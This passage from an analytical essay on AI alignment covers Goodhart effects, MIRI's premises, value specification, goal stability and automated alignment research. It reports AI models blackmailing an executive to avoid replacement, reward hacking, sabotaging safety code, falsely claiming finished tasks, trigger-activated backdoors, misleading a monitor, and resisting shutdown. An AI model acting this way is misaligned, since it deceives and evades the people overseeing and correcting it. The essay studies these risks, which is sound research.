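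The variances of *V* and *X* add up to 2, so the standard deviation of *M* is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The winning option therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since *V* and *X* vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high score:

average of *V* when *M* is *m* = *m*/2

The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is luck. Builders who expected 4.6 will be disappointed, but an option chosen at random would have averaged 0. With a million options, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Searching harder increases the disappointment but also improves the result, so an imperfect measure is not enough to produce the disasters in Yudkowsky's stories.

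The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, which means extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A standard normal error exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. Suppose instead that an error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*², so that one in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. Among 1,000 options, the largest error is typically about 38, while the best true value is still only about 3. The option with the largest error nearly always wins, and its true value is close to that of a random option, averaging about 0.1. Searching more options now makes the result worse. With a million options, the winner typically scores about 1,200, but its true value averages about 0.003.

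*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a related result about language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward from a second model that imitates human ratings, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are independent of true value and have light tails, relaxing the penalty can yield as much true value as anyone wants. If the tails are heavy, a model can earn an enormous reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than it was at the start. The researchers also examined some existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about those models, but they warned that future sources of reward might be different.

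In the Outcome Pump story, the error isn't even independent of the value. For the first hundred metres, moving farther from the fire usually makes a person safer. Beyond that, the quickest ways to add distance tend to be lethal, so a search for extreme distance favours outcomes in which the person dies.

### Testing in small steps

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought it unlikely that anyone could build a Friendly AI before a general AI, because a Friendly AI would be more complex and nobody could test it incrementally.

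Premise 3 depends on the claim that people won't know how to specify good goals by the time they can build a general AI. This differs from the literal claim about order, which is almost true by definition because a Friendly AI with general abilities is itself a general AI, so it could be the first one but can't come before it. The extra complexity of a safe machine makes the claim about knowledge plausible but doesn't prove it, because people can learn how to control a machine before they build it, as Fermi did with his reactor.

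Software companies release almost finished programs to volunteers, who report faults for the companies to fix. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued that testing a superintelligence this way would be a bad idea, because one failure could be catastrophic and there would be only one test run. A person can play the part of the AI in a test of the safety measures while AI is at about human level, but not once it is much cleverer than people.

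The "one test run" assumes a sudden jump to superintelligence. So far, developers have moved in smaller steps, testing each model before building a stronger one, and this does uncover faults. But a weaker system may pass because it hasn't found the harmful options. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can only do so by making people happy. After an upgrade it considers injecting people with heroin, and the programmers forbid drugs. Later it considers altering people's brains instead, and by then it understands the programmers well enough to hide the plan. It passed the first tests without cheating because it had fewer options. How well a test result predicts a stronger system's behavior therefore depends on how many new options that system has.

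Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also claimed that human values are too inconsistent and changeable for anyone to program into a machine. That would make the obstacle permanent rather than just a delay, but the claim seems too strong. Courts and parents act on inconsistent values, and a specification could record disagreements or leave disputed questions to people. A better argument in the same paper is that people already have human values and are still not safe. They lie, steal and kill, so even a machine that fully learned human values might not be safe.

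### The evidence from language models

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that specifying values had turned out to be easier than MIRI's writers had led people to expect. His evidence was OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, which usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions and does what you meant even when your instructions are imprecise. For example, if you told it to get your mother out of a building, it would not blow up the building to do so.

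Barnett thought GPT-4's value judgments were nearly as good as an average person's, and GPT-4 states them openly. Openness matters because an AI that understood human values perfectly would still be useless as a guide to them if it lied or stayed silent. He expected that people would soon be able to describe any outcome to a model like GPT-4 and use its answer as a "human value function", a procedure that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. This would still leave the problem of making another AI pursue the outcomes the function rates highly. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he did not accuse MIRI of believing that AI would fail to understand people.

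Barnett argued that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes had set average human judgement as the standard, since the wish left out the judgements that *you* would make about your mother. This was his answer to the possible objection that the standard is too low.

Barnett relied on general experience with GPT-4 rather than a systematic test, but his critics mostly accepted his description. The dates also support his view. GPT-4 was giving sensible moral advice in 2023, more than two years before any model scored above about 6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Good judgement on everyday moral questions therefore came before research-level answers, probably because people have written a vast amount about how to treat one another, and a model trained to continue text learns from it. Yudkowsky's comparison with *Artificial Addition* seems to have failed a second time, since training produced something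 close to ordinary moral sense without anyone entering it by hand.

### Knowing and caring

In his reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He considers prediction straightforward in theory and thinks the hard part is getting a particular target into a system's preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes that target complicated, and better predictions about people don't solve the problem of getting a system to prefer it.

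A commenter suggested that the target was no longer complicated, because a program could contain a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and an instruction like that has always been available without solving the problem.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. As another commenter pointed out, a stranger on the telephone doesn't know the context and is far too slow to consult about every decision. A language model has neither limitation to the same degree. There is also an established way to use a model's knowledge. Stephen McAleese noted in the same discussion that the reward model used to train a language model starts as a copy of a language model, so it should contain all of the original's knowledge about people.

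However, a system that can consult a judge billions of times can also search for the judge's mistakes. This is again the problem of choosing by an imperfect measure. The judge's accuracy on everyday cases reveals very little about the tail of its errors, because a hard search leads to unusual cases. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of failures includes object-recognition networks from 2013 that detected objects in certain patterns of noise. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found count somewhat against this worry, but only for the reward models they tested.

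Another commenter doubted that being able to point to the right target more easily is good news by itself. As a model's understanding of the world improves, every concept in it becomes easier to point to, including wrong targets such as "whatever the raters will approve". The right target needs to be easier to reach than the wrong ones, and better understanding may not change which is easier.

Soares thought that Barnett had mistaken the easy part of specifying values for the whole. A model may answer dilemmas as well as a person does, and know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In Soares's view, specification also requires identifying concepts that stay good when a powerful system pursues them as hard as it can, and good answers to dilemmas don't supply those concepts. He didn't think people could state them directly either, and thought they would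 have to use an indirect method, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim an AI at what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

Barnett asked for a prediction of a moral task that people can do but models will still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with an indirect method by itself. He conceded that this would test the relevant ability only loosely. It is mostly a test of original philosophy, which few people would pass. The exchange doesn't refute Barnett's claim about ordinary judgement, but Soares is right that a superintelligence would need more than that.

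### What the early texts said

Both sides can quote MIRI's early writings, because MIRI's authors treated specification and motivation as separate difficulties and worried about both.

Barnett quotes the institute's technical agenda as warning that it isn't enough for a system to be able to work out the intended goal. People learned that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they kept using contraception. This warning and the smile fable, in which the AI converses with its programmers and understands them well, both support Yudkowsky's account of what he and his colleagues believed.

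But the same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, and proposes that machines learn them from data, much as they learn to recognise cats. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. The warning seems to be about more than motivation, since the broom faithfully pursues the objective it was given.

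In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the essay was never about what an AI could predict, and that its example doesn't contain an AI. That fits the text, which is about how much a wish has to contain. But the Outcome Pump, the device in that example, pursues its target perfectly, so the essay shows that a short target is dangerous, not that instilling a target is difficult. That danger matters much less once a system can learn a long target.

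The early writers also appear to have got the timing wrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be so good with language before it could match people at science generally. Language understanding came years before the last moment, when it would have been too late to help with specification, so people have time to use it.

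The dispute that still matters is over whether the tool is useful. After Barnett clarified his claim, Bensinger replied that MIRI had never considered such a tool an important part of the alignment problem, and that he didn't expect it to solve much of the problem. He also asked for concrete examples of how good language skills would help. One commenter proposed making AI systems think in written words that people can read. This helps people monitor a system, but it doesn't help them decide what the system should aim for.

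### Good judgement and bad conduct

Barnett restated his position a year later in terms of behaviour. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This version is easier to test because it concerns what models do as well as what they say is right.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked language models which values they endorsed in situations from twelve cultures, then had them choose between actions that did or didn't fit those values. The match was far from complete and varied considerably between models and situations. The actions were written options on a questionnaire, so the study is better evidence of inconsistency than of misconduct.

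In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested something closer to real conduct by giving sixteen models from several companies control of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model found out that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. Instructions that forbade such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

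These models evidently recognized that blackmail was wrong, so a better statement of human values would not have helped. That supports the distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. It is weaker evidence about how models usually behave, since Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other ways out, and companies have since replaced the models. Vojta Kovařík, another participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay, took a middle position. He thought that current models care about people's preferences, but that it is difficult to get powerful ones to do so robustly. He would be more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody could talk out of their rules, without relying on separate filters.

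### Where the lag remains

Yudkowsky's remaining objection to using what models have learned is that they have learned the wrong things. He argued that a superintelligence should have values such as corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown, or a preference for having little impact on the world. People don't have these values, so he thought human writing wouldn't contain them. A commenter replied that people write about them all the time, and that corrigibility is close to "keep doing what these people say". A model can learn to describe these values, but human writing contains no record of how they work in an agent much more capable than the people correcting it, because no such agent has existed.

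The same shortage affects moral judgement in general. If a model produces a proof that no mathematician expected, people or a computer can check it line by line, so training can push mathematical ability past the human level. But if a model recommends a way of organising society that most thoughtful people reject, it may be right, or the recommendation may come from an error in its idea of what is good. People can ask for its reasons, but if the model is also extremely persuasive, whether they find those reasons convincing is a weak check.

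## Whether good goals can be added to a system already built

In his 2013 reply to Fox and Sotala's critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky argued against the hope that people who build a capable machine by trial and error could give it good goals afterwards. He wrote that neither he nor his critics knew how to make a "self-modifying heuristic soup" Friendly once a hard takeoff had begun. By "heuristic soup" he meant a system assembled from many methods that happen to work.

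He didn't claim to have proved that adding good goals to an existing system is impossible. Someone might one day find a method exact enough to work even on a system not designed for it. He compared this to getting Google Maps to play chess with its route-finding software.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) had already rejected an added conscience, a module that stops an AI from doing what it would otherwise prefer. The paper wanted designers to find an AI that prefers to be Friendly in the first place. An added restraint has to survive every later change to the system, and the system's own preferences give it no reason to keep the restraint.

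### A billion chances to fail

The second half of premise 3 is that good goals won't last in a system built by accumulating methods. As the first section explained, goals that face an independent chance *p* of damage at each of *n* modifications survive with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a billion and the system makes a billion modifications, this comes to about 63%. To keep it below 1%, the builders would need a *p* of about one in 100 billion.

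Testing can't establish a rate that low. By a standard rule in statistics, *N* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. The builders would have to observe 300 billion modifications without a failure, 300 times as many as the system will make. This helps explain why Yudkowsky wanted a design that removed the repeated risk. He thought such a design might be possible because a computer chip carries out its instructions almost perfectly, so an exact argument about the code could cover every modification.

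The total risk depends on the number of changes, *n*, as much as on the risk of each change, *p*. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 of a million code changes. If *p* is one in a billion, that many changes carry a total risk of only 0.1%, whereas 80 changes with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of 55%.

### When the risk stops growing

The risk might fall as the system becomes a better programmer. If *p* starts at 1% and falls by a tenth at each step, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, the individual risks add up to 10% and the chance of at least one failure levels off near 9.5%. About two thirds of the risk comes in the first ten steps, when the system is weakest and people are best able to check its work.

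But *p* has to keep falling towards zero. If it levelled off at one in a billion, another billion steps would raise the total from 9.5% to about 67%. *p* could also rise, because a more capable system may make larger changes that are harder to check.

Failures may also share a cause. Suppose the same procedure approves every change and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that will let the goals go wrong. If it has no flaw, every change is safe. The total risk is then 1%, however many changes are made.

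The table compares these cases. In each of them, the first change carries a 1% risk.

| How the risk behaves | Total after 100 changes | Total after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1%, with independent failures | 63% | practically 100% |
| Equals 1% divided by the number of the change | 5% | 19% |
| Falls by a tenth at each change | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Comes from one flaw shared by all changes | 1% | 1% |

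However, layers of protection help less when their failures share a cause. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one case in a thousand if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if a shared weakness makes them always fail together. In the discussion of Fox and Sotala's critique, defenders of layered security argued that several imperfect barriers must be better than one. Others replied that a much cleverer machine might find a single weakness in all of them that no person had thought of.

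The formula also assumes that damage is permanent. Suppose instead that at each step a sound system has a chance *p* of damage and a damaged one has a chance *r* of repair. In the long run, the system is damaged for a fraction *p*/(*p* + *r*) of the time. If *p* is one in a million and *r* is one in a thousand, that fraction is 0.1%, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Training a neural network is a little like this. Gradient descent may change every weight millions of times, but later steps correct earlier mistakes, so nobody treats each change as a separate chance of ruining the network. But those steps correct only what the loss measures. Repair also comes too late if the damaged system first does something irreversible or prevents people from repairing it.

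### A system that guards its own goals

A system might itself help to protect its goals from damage. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that made him want to, because taking it would lead to killings. An AI that plans ahead should likewise reject a modification that would change its goals, if it can correctly predict the effects.

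If this is right, failures aren't independent, since the system checks each change against the goals it already has. A more capable system would predict better, so *p* would also fall. But a system with bad goals would likewise resist attempts to add good ones. The builders would need to get the goals right before the system became able to defend them.

The outcome is less clear for a heuristic soup, which may have no single goal to defend, only many habits that conflict in unusual cases. It might let its builders change it for longer, but it would also do less to stop its own conduct from drifting. The result is also much harder to predict when builders modify a system through a new round of training, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

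### Starting from the methods people have

Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about much of the danger but drew a different practical conclusion. In 2016 he discussed "prosaic" AGI, his term for artificial general intelligence built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, since learning algorithms with enough computing power had often outperformed methods that required an understanding of how to think.

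Christiano gave the example of a company run by a learning system that maximises profit. While the system is weak, the law can restrain it and the shareholders can collect the money. A much stronger one might influence government policy or manipulate people, and nobody had a way to train it to act on its shareholders' real wishes. He noted that people could already write code that might produce superhuman performance given enough computing power. They couldn't write corresponding code for alignment, and he didn't expect building the system to teach them how, which is close to premise 3.

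He concluded that researchers should start working on alignment for existing methods, now called prosaic alignment. Waiting for the details of future systems would help less than it seems. Even if each possible design needed a completely different approach, researchers could begin with the most likely one. If its probability were one quarter, knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient.

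Christiano also doubted the claim, common at MIRI, that such systems can't be aligned. Showing this would require ruling out every method anyone might think of, and he knew of no argument that came close. If the claim were true, finding out would be very important, because people would then have to prevent a catastrophe by agreeing not to build the systems.

Developers have since closed part of the gap that Christiano described. After a language model has learned to continue text, they put it through post-training, a much shorter stage that uses chosen examples, human ratings and automatic scores to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers thus routinely add good conduct to a system already built, so the claim that nobody can do this is false of present models, at least for ordinary conduct. It is harder to say whether that conduct would survive a large increase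 in ability.

### Whether good conduct keeps up with ability

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that good behavior learned in training would not carry over when an AI became much more capable. He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI learns to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Its abilities carry over to the new situations, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not.

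Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, just as counting apples and counting sheep both lead to arithmetic. Nothing pulls a system as strongly towards the goals its makers intended. Restraints also conflict with what the system learns about getting results, because being switched off interferes with nearly any goal. Better reasoning would therefore tend to gradually weaken the restraints.

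He called the moment when abilities spread this widely a "sharp left turn". It doesn't require self-improvement. People became far more capable than other animals without redesigning their own brains, and they did not adopt the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, though evolution selected for that.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the human case had an unusual cause. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Pope estimated that a brain updates itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Human culture then let people pass on some of their learning. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

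AI developers don't discard learning on this scale. They use most of their computing power on a few large training runs, so there is no comparable amount of wasted effort that a system could suddenly exploit. Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, either through AI doing AI research or through AI gathering its own training data. He expected it to be less abrupt than the human one and to allow experiments.

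*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that Pope went too far in saying that people should stop citing evolution altogether. By that standard, almost any comparison would be worthless once someone had explained the mechanism behind it. A commenter on Pope's essay pointed out that people made another great leap when they took up farming, long after culture had begun. Pope has nonetheless weakened the evidence for a sudden jump in ability. His explanation is a weaker reply to Soares's point about shutdown, which depends on what helps a system reach its goals and would apply even if abilities grew gradually.

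Pope also made a more direct case that alignment methods survive technical progress. He listed eight alignment techniques, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better training settings and more efficient use of chips. He expected some advances to disrupt some techniques, but thought ordinary engineering could deal with that, and he didn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. His main exception was interpretability, which depends on the internal details of a particular kind of network. These were untested expectations, and he urged researchers to pick pairs from the lists and test them.

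Even if Pope is right about all 88, he has shown only that people can reapply a technique after an advance. Developers repeat the alignment work on each new model and check the results, because good conduct doesn't pass automatically from a model to its successor. A system that redesigned itself would have to keep its good conduct through the change, or aim to repeat that work on the new version. Pope acknowledged that an AI that repeatedly refined its own training data would be riskier, because data shape a model's values far more than architecture does. He wrote that odd feedback loops could move it away from values compatible with ours over many rounds, though he thought the risk manageable.

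The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision an AI will have. That seems right, because Soares's prediction is about a system that has begun to work things out for itself, while most of Pope's examples are advances made by people.

Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass important thresholds of ability without the turn. AI has since passed several that looked distant in 2022, including the hardest problems on FrontierMath, and ordinary safety training still works on the new models. This should count somewhat against his prediction. But he named no particular thresholds, and he said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not sway him much. He also admitted that most of the warning signs he expected had already appeared, so anyone still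 unconvinced would probably remain so until it was too late. Newer systems have not always behaved reassuringly either. In 2026, agents from more than one company took serious actions that nobody had authorised.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Two experiments from 2025 show how far the effects of a small change can spread. In February, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow task. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none.

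The effect depended on the apparent reason for the bad code. When the training examples had users ask for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model did not misbehave elsewhere. In another version, the researchers included the insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. That model behaved badly when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

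In November, Anthropic reported a similar effect in a setting closer to its normal training. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests on which those tricks worked. When the model learned to cheat this way, which is called reward hacking, its other bad conduct also increased. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

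Further training on human ratings made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Yudkowsky would have expected this from a goal added to a system already built. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by at least three quarters, presumably because it no longer learned that it was the sort of system that breaks rules.

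These results undermine any assumption that each modification carries a tiny, separate risk. One narrow change can affect many kinds of behaviour at once, and the chance of damage from a careless training run is far higher than one in a billion. Betley and colleagues had not expected the effect they found, whereas Anthropic's researchers designed their experiment to look for one, but fairly simple tests revealed the problem in both studies. Broad effects can also help builders. Anthropic's remedy changed one lesson and improved conduct in many situations.

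### Machines that correct other machines

If each new system needs its own alignment work, that work has to keep pace with the systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do some of it. They had Claude Opus 4.8 act as a researcher and correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's rules.

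Five AI researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the AI researchers shared their findings and tried again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any of the benchmark questions. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

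The score on each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that made half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This prevented the AI researchers from concentrating on whichever benchmark was easiest.

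The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a further benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones in nearly all of a set of audits, in which another AI holds conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the AI researchers optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so good results required several different measures of the same fault.

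Even when a failure was mitigated, much of it remained. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set of AI researchers achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to each spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The people could not revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to get lucky scores.

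A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these the AI submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from the 39 attempts. They noted that the AIs doing the research were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on its score might tamper with the tests themselves.

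One trial came closer to the situation in which an AI has to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it reached 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is a striking result for so little data, though 65% probably overstates the method's success a little, because the early version had already had some training on good conduct and the researchers used the same kind of audit to choose the best set and to report its score.

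Sixty hours is short compared with the months between generations of models, so it counts against premise 4 if a takeoff proceeds at that pace, but it is long compared with the four-hour rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Chen and colleagues also expect the harder failures to take much longer to correct, because some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Capability is usually easier to measure than alignment, so it could improve faster even with AI working on both.

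Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last after a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters most for a system that redesigns itself, because it would put its successors through such training repeatedly. People also already knew how to measure the ten failures in the experiment. If a new system had a fault nobody had seen before, the AI researchers would have no score to improve.

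### Errors that look like success

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, examines the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. People begin with an AI they have good reason to trust. It helps them align a somewhat stronger one and estimate the chance that this new AI is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is reassuring, the new AI joins the work on its successor, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

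Bowkis and colleagues think this could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Some research tasks require judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as whether good behaviour in a test means good behaviour in the world. An AI trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving the ones they miss. Some of these may be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an AI might give a file a name that reveals to another model that it is being tested.

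Current systems report success too readily. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but they may find it much harder when the task is to judge a long argument that a new AI is safe.

Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will do so once in ten billion cases. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and each would wrongly clear the system if it were false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. AI researchers with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, so producing many studies can make a weak case look very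 strong.

Scientists usually find such mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments and Einstein's theory led them to give it up. Their mistake put nobody in danger. But if people wrongly believe that a powerful AI is safe, they could deploy it and might not get another attempt.

This brings back the accumulating-failure argument on a different scale. If each generation has a 2% chance of a serious, undetected error, the chance of at least one over 20 generations is 33%. The number of generations, *n*, is tiny compared with Yudkowsky's billion, but nobody has grounds for claiming that *p*, the chance of error in each generation, is tiny too. Further errors might also become more likely after the first, because a misaligned AI would be helping to judge its successor. Better methods could make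 *p* fall with each generation, as in the more hopeful arithmetic above, but people would need to be able to tell that it was falling.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from a more obvious failure, in which researchers know they haven't found a way to align the next system and can decline to use that system. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that alarms and monitors could help by revealing that an approach was unsafe while people could still abandon it. But he expected people to fix the fault that had set off the alarm and continue with the same approach.

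## What the principled route requires and how far it has got

A theory that made a self-improving AI safe would have to specify what the system should aim for. It would also have to explain how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about, and give some assurance that every successor the system builds will keep the same goal.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that keeping a goal fixed while a system rewrites itself was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought the hard part was finding a way to state goals that wouldn't lead to everyone's death. In 2013 he co-wrote a paper on an obstacle to keeping goals fixed during self-rewriting.

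The 2004 essay lists the heuristic route among the ways to wipe out humanity, along with having a theory that is good enough to preserve an AI's goal every time it rewrites its own code but not good enough for choosing the goal.

### A target for the system

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed.

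The AI would look for three kinds of trouble in its predictions. "Spread" means it can't tell what someone would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Stopping something should also take much less agreement than making it happen. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt would fail visibly and safely.

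CEV avoids the difficulty of writing down human values by specifying a question and leaving the AI to find the answer. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that worked out the mass from evidence.

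Nobody has written the extrapolation procedure. Yudkowsky thought that ordinary programming was hopeless for the task and that people would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that he considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as it came out, and adds that human values may not converge. Arbital's answer is that the AI should leave alone whatever people would still disagree about, such as pizza toppings. If the procedure found no agreement even on not being killed, its designers would probably have defined it badly.

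They could then try another definition, but Arbital points out that if a project tried a dozen, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. The entry recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited task and leaving CEV for a later one.

A flaw that came to light in 2023 shows how easily such a definition can go wrong. To illustrate how a minority with strong feelings might protect what it cares about, Arbital had cited a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which different views bargain as if in a parliament. If the bargaining fails, each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed what this does when a few members truly want to harm the rest. Suppose that 1% would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, failed bargaining is worth on average

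0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to implement CEV.

### Choosing from inside the world

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to every outcome of each option and picks the option with the best average result. The theory assumes that the agent is separate from the world it reasons about and has unlimited time to think. A real machine is smaller than that world, runs on hardware that its own actions can affect, and may have to predict its own future behaviour.

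An AI system also has to act before it has worked out all the consequences of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of being unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Such doubt is reasonable, but probability theory rules it out by requiring you to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally certain of both.

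The difficulty gets worse when a machine reasons about its own code. Suppose it must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It might prove that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and so take the five. The proof can be valid, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, and the machine never takes the ten. MIRI's researchers called this the five-and-ten problem. Because valid reasoning can lead to such an absurd choice, designers need an account of what "if I did this" should mean to an agent whose code already determines its choice.

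### Trusting a successor

In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with proofs of safety. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* frames the problem as how the first agent can trust later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

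Suppose that agent A reasons with a fixed set of axioms and rules, called *T*. The argument runs as follows.

1. A takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe.
2. A considers building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. A can't check B's actions one by one beforehand, because B will think of actions that A hasn't.
3. A knows that B will do something only after proving in *T* that it is safe.
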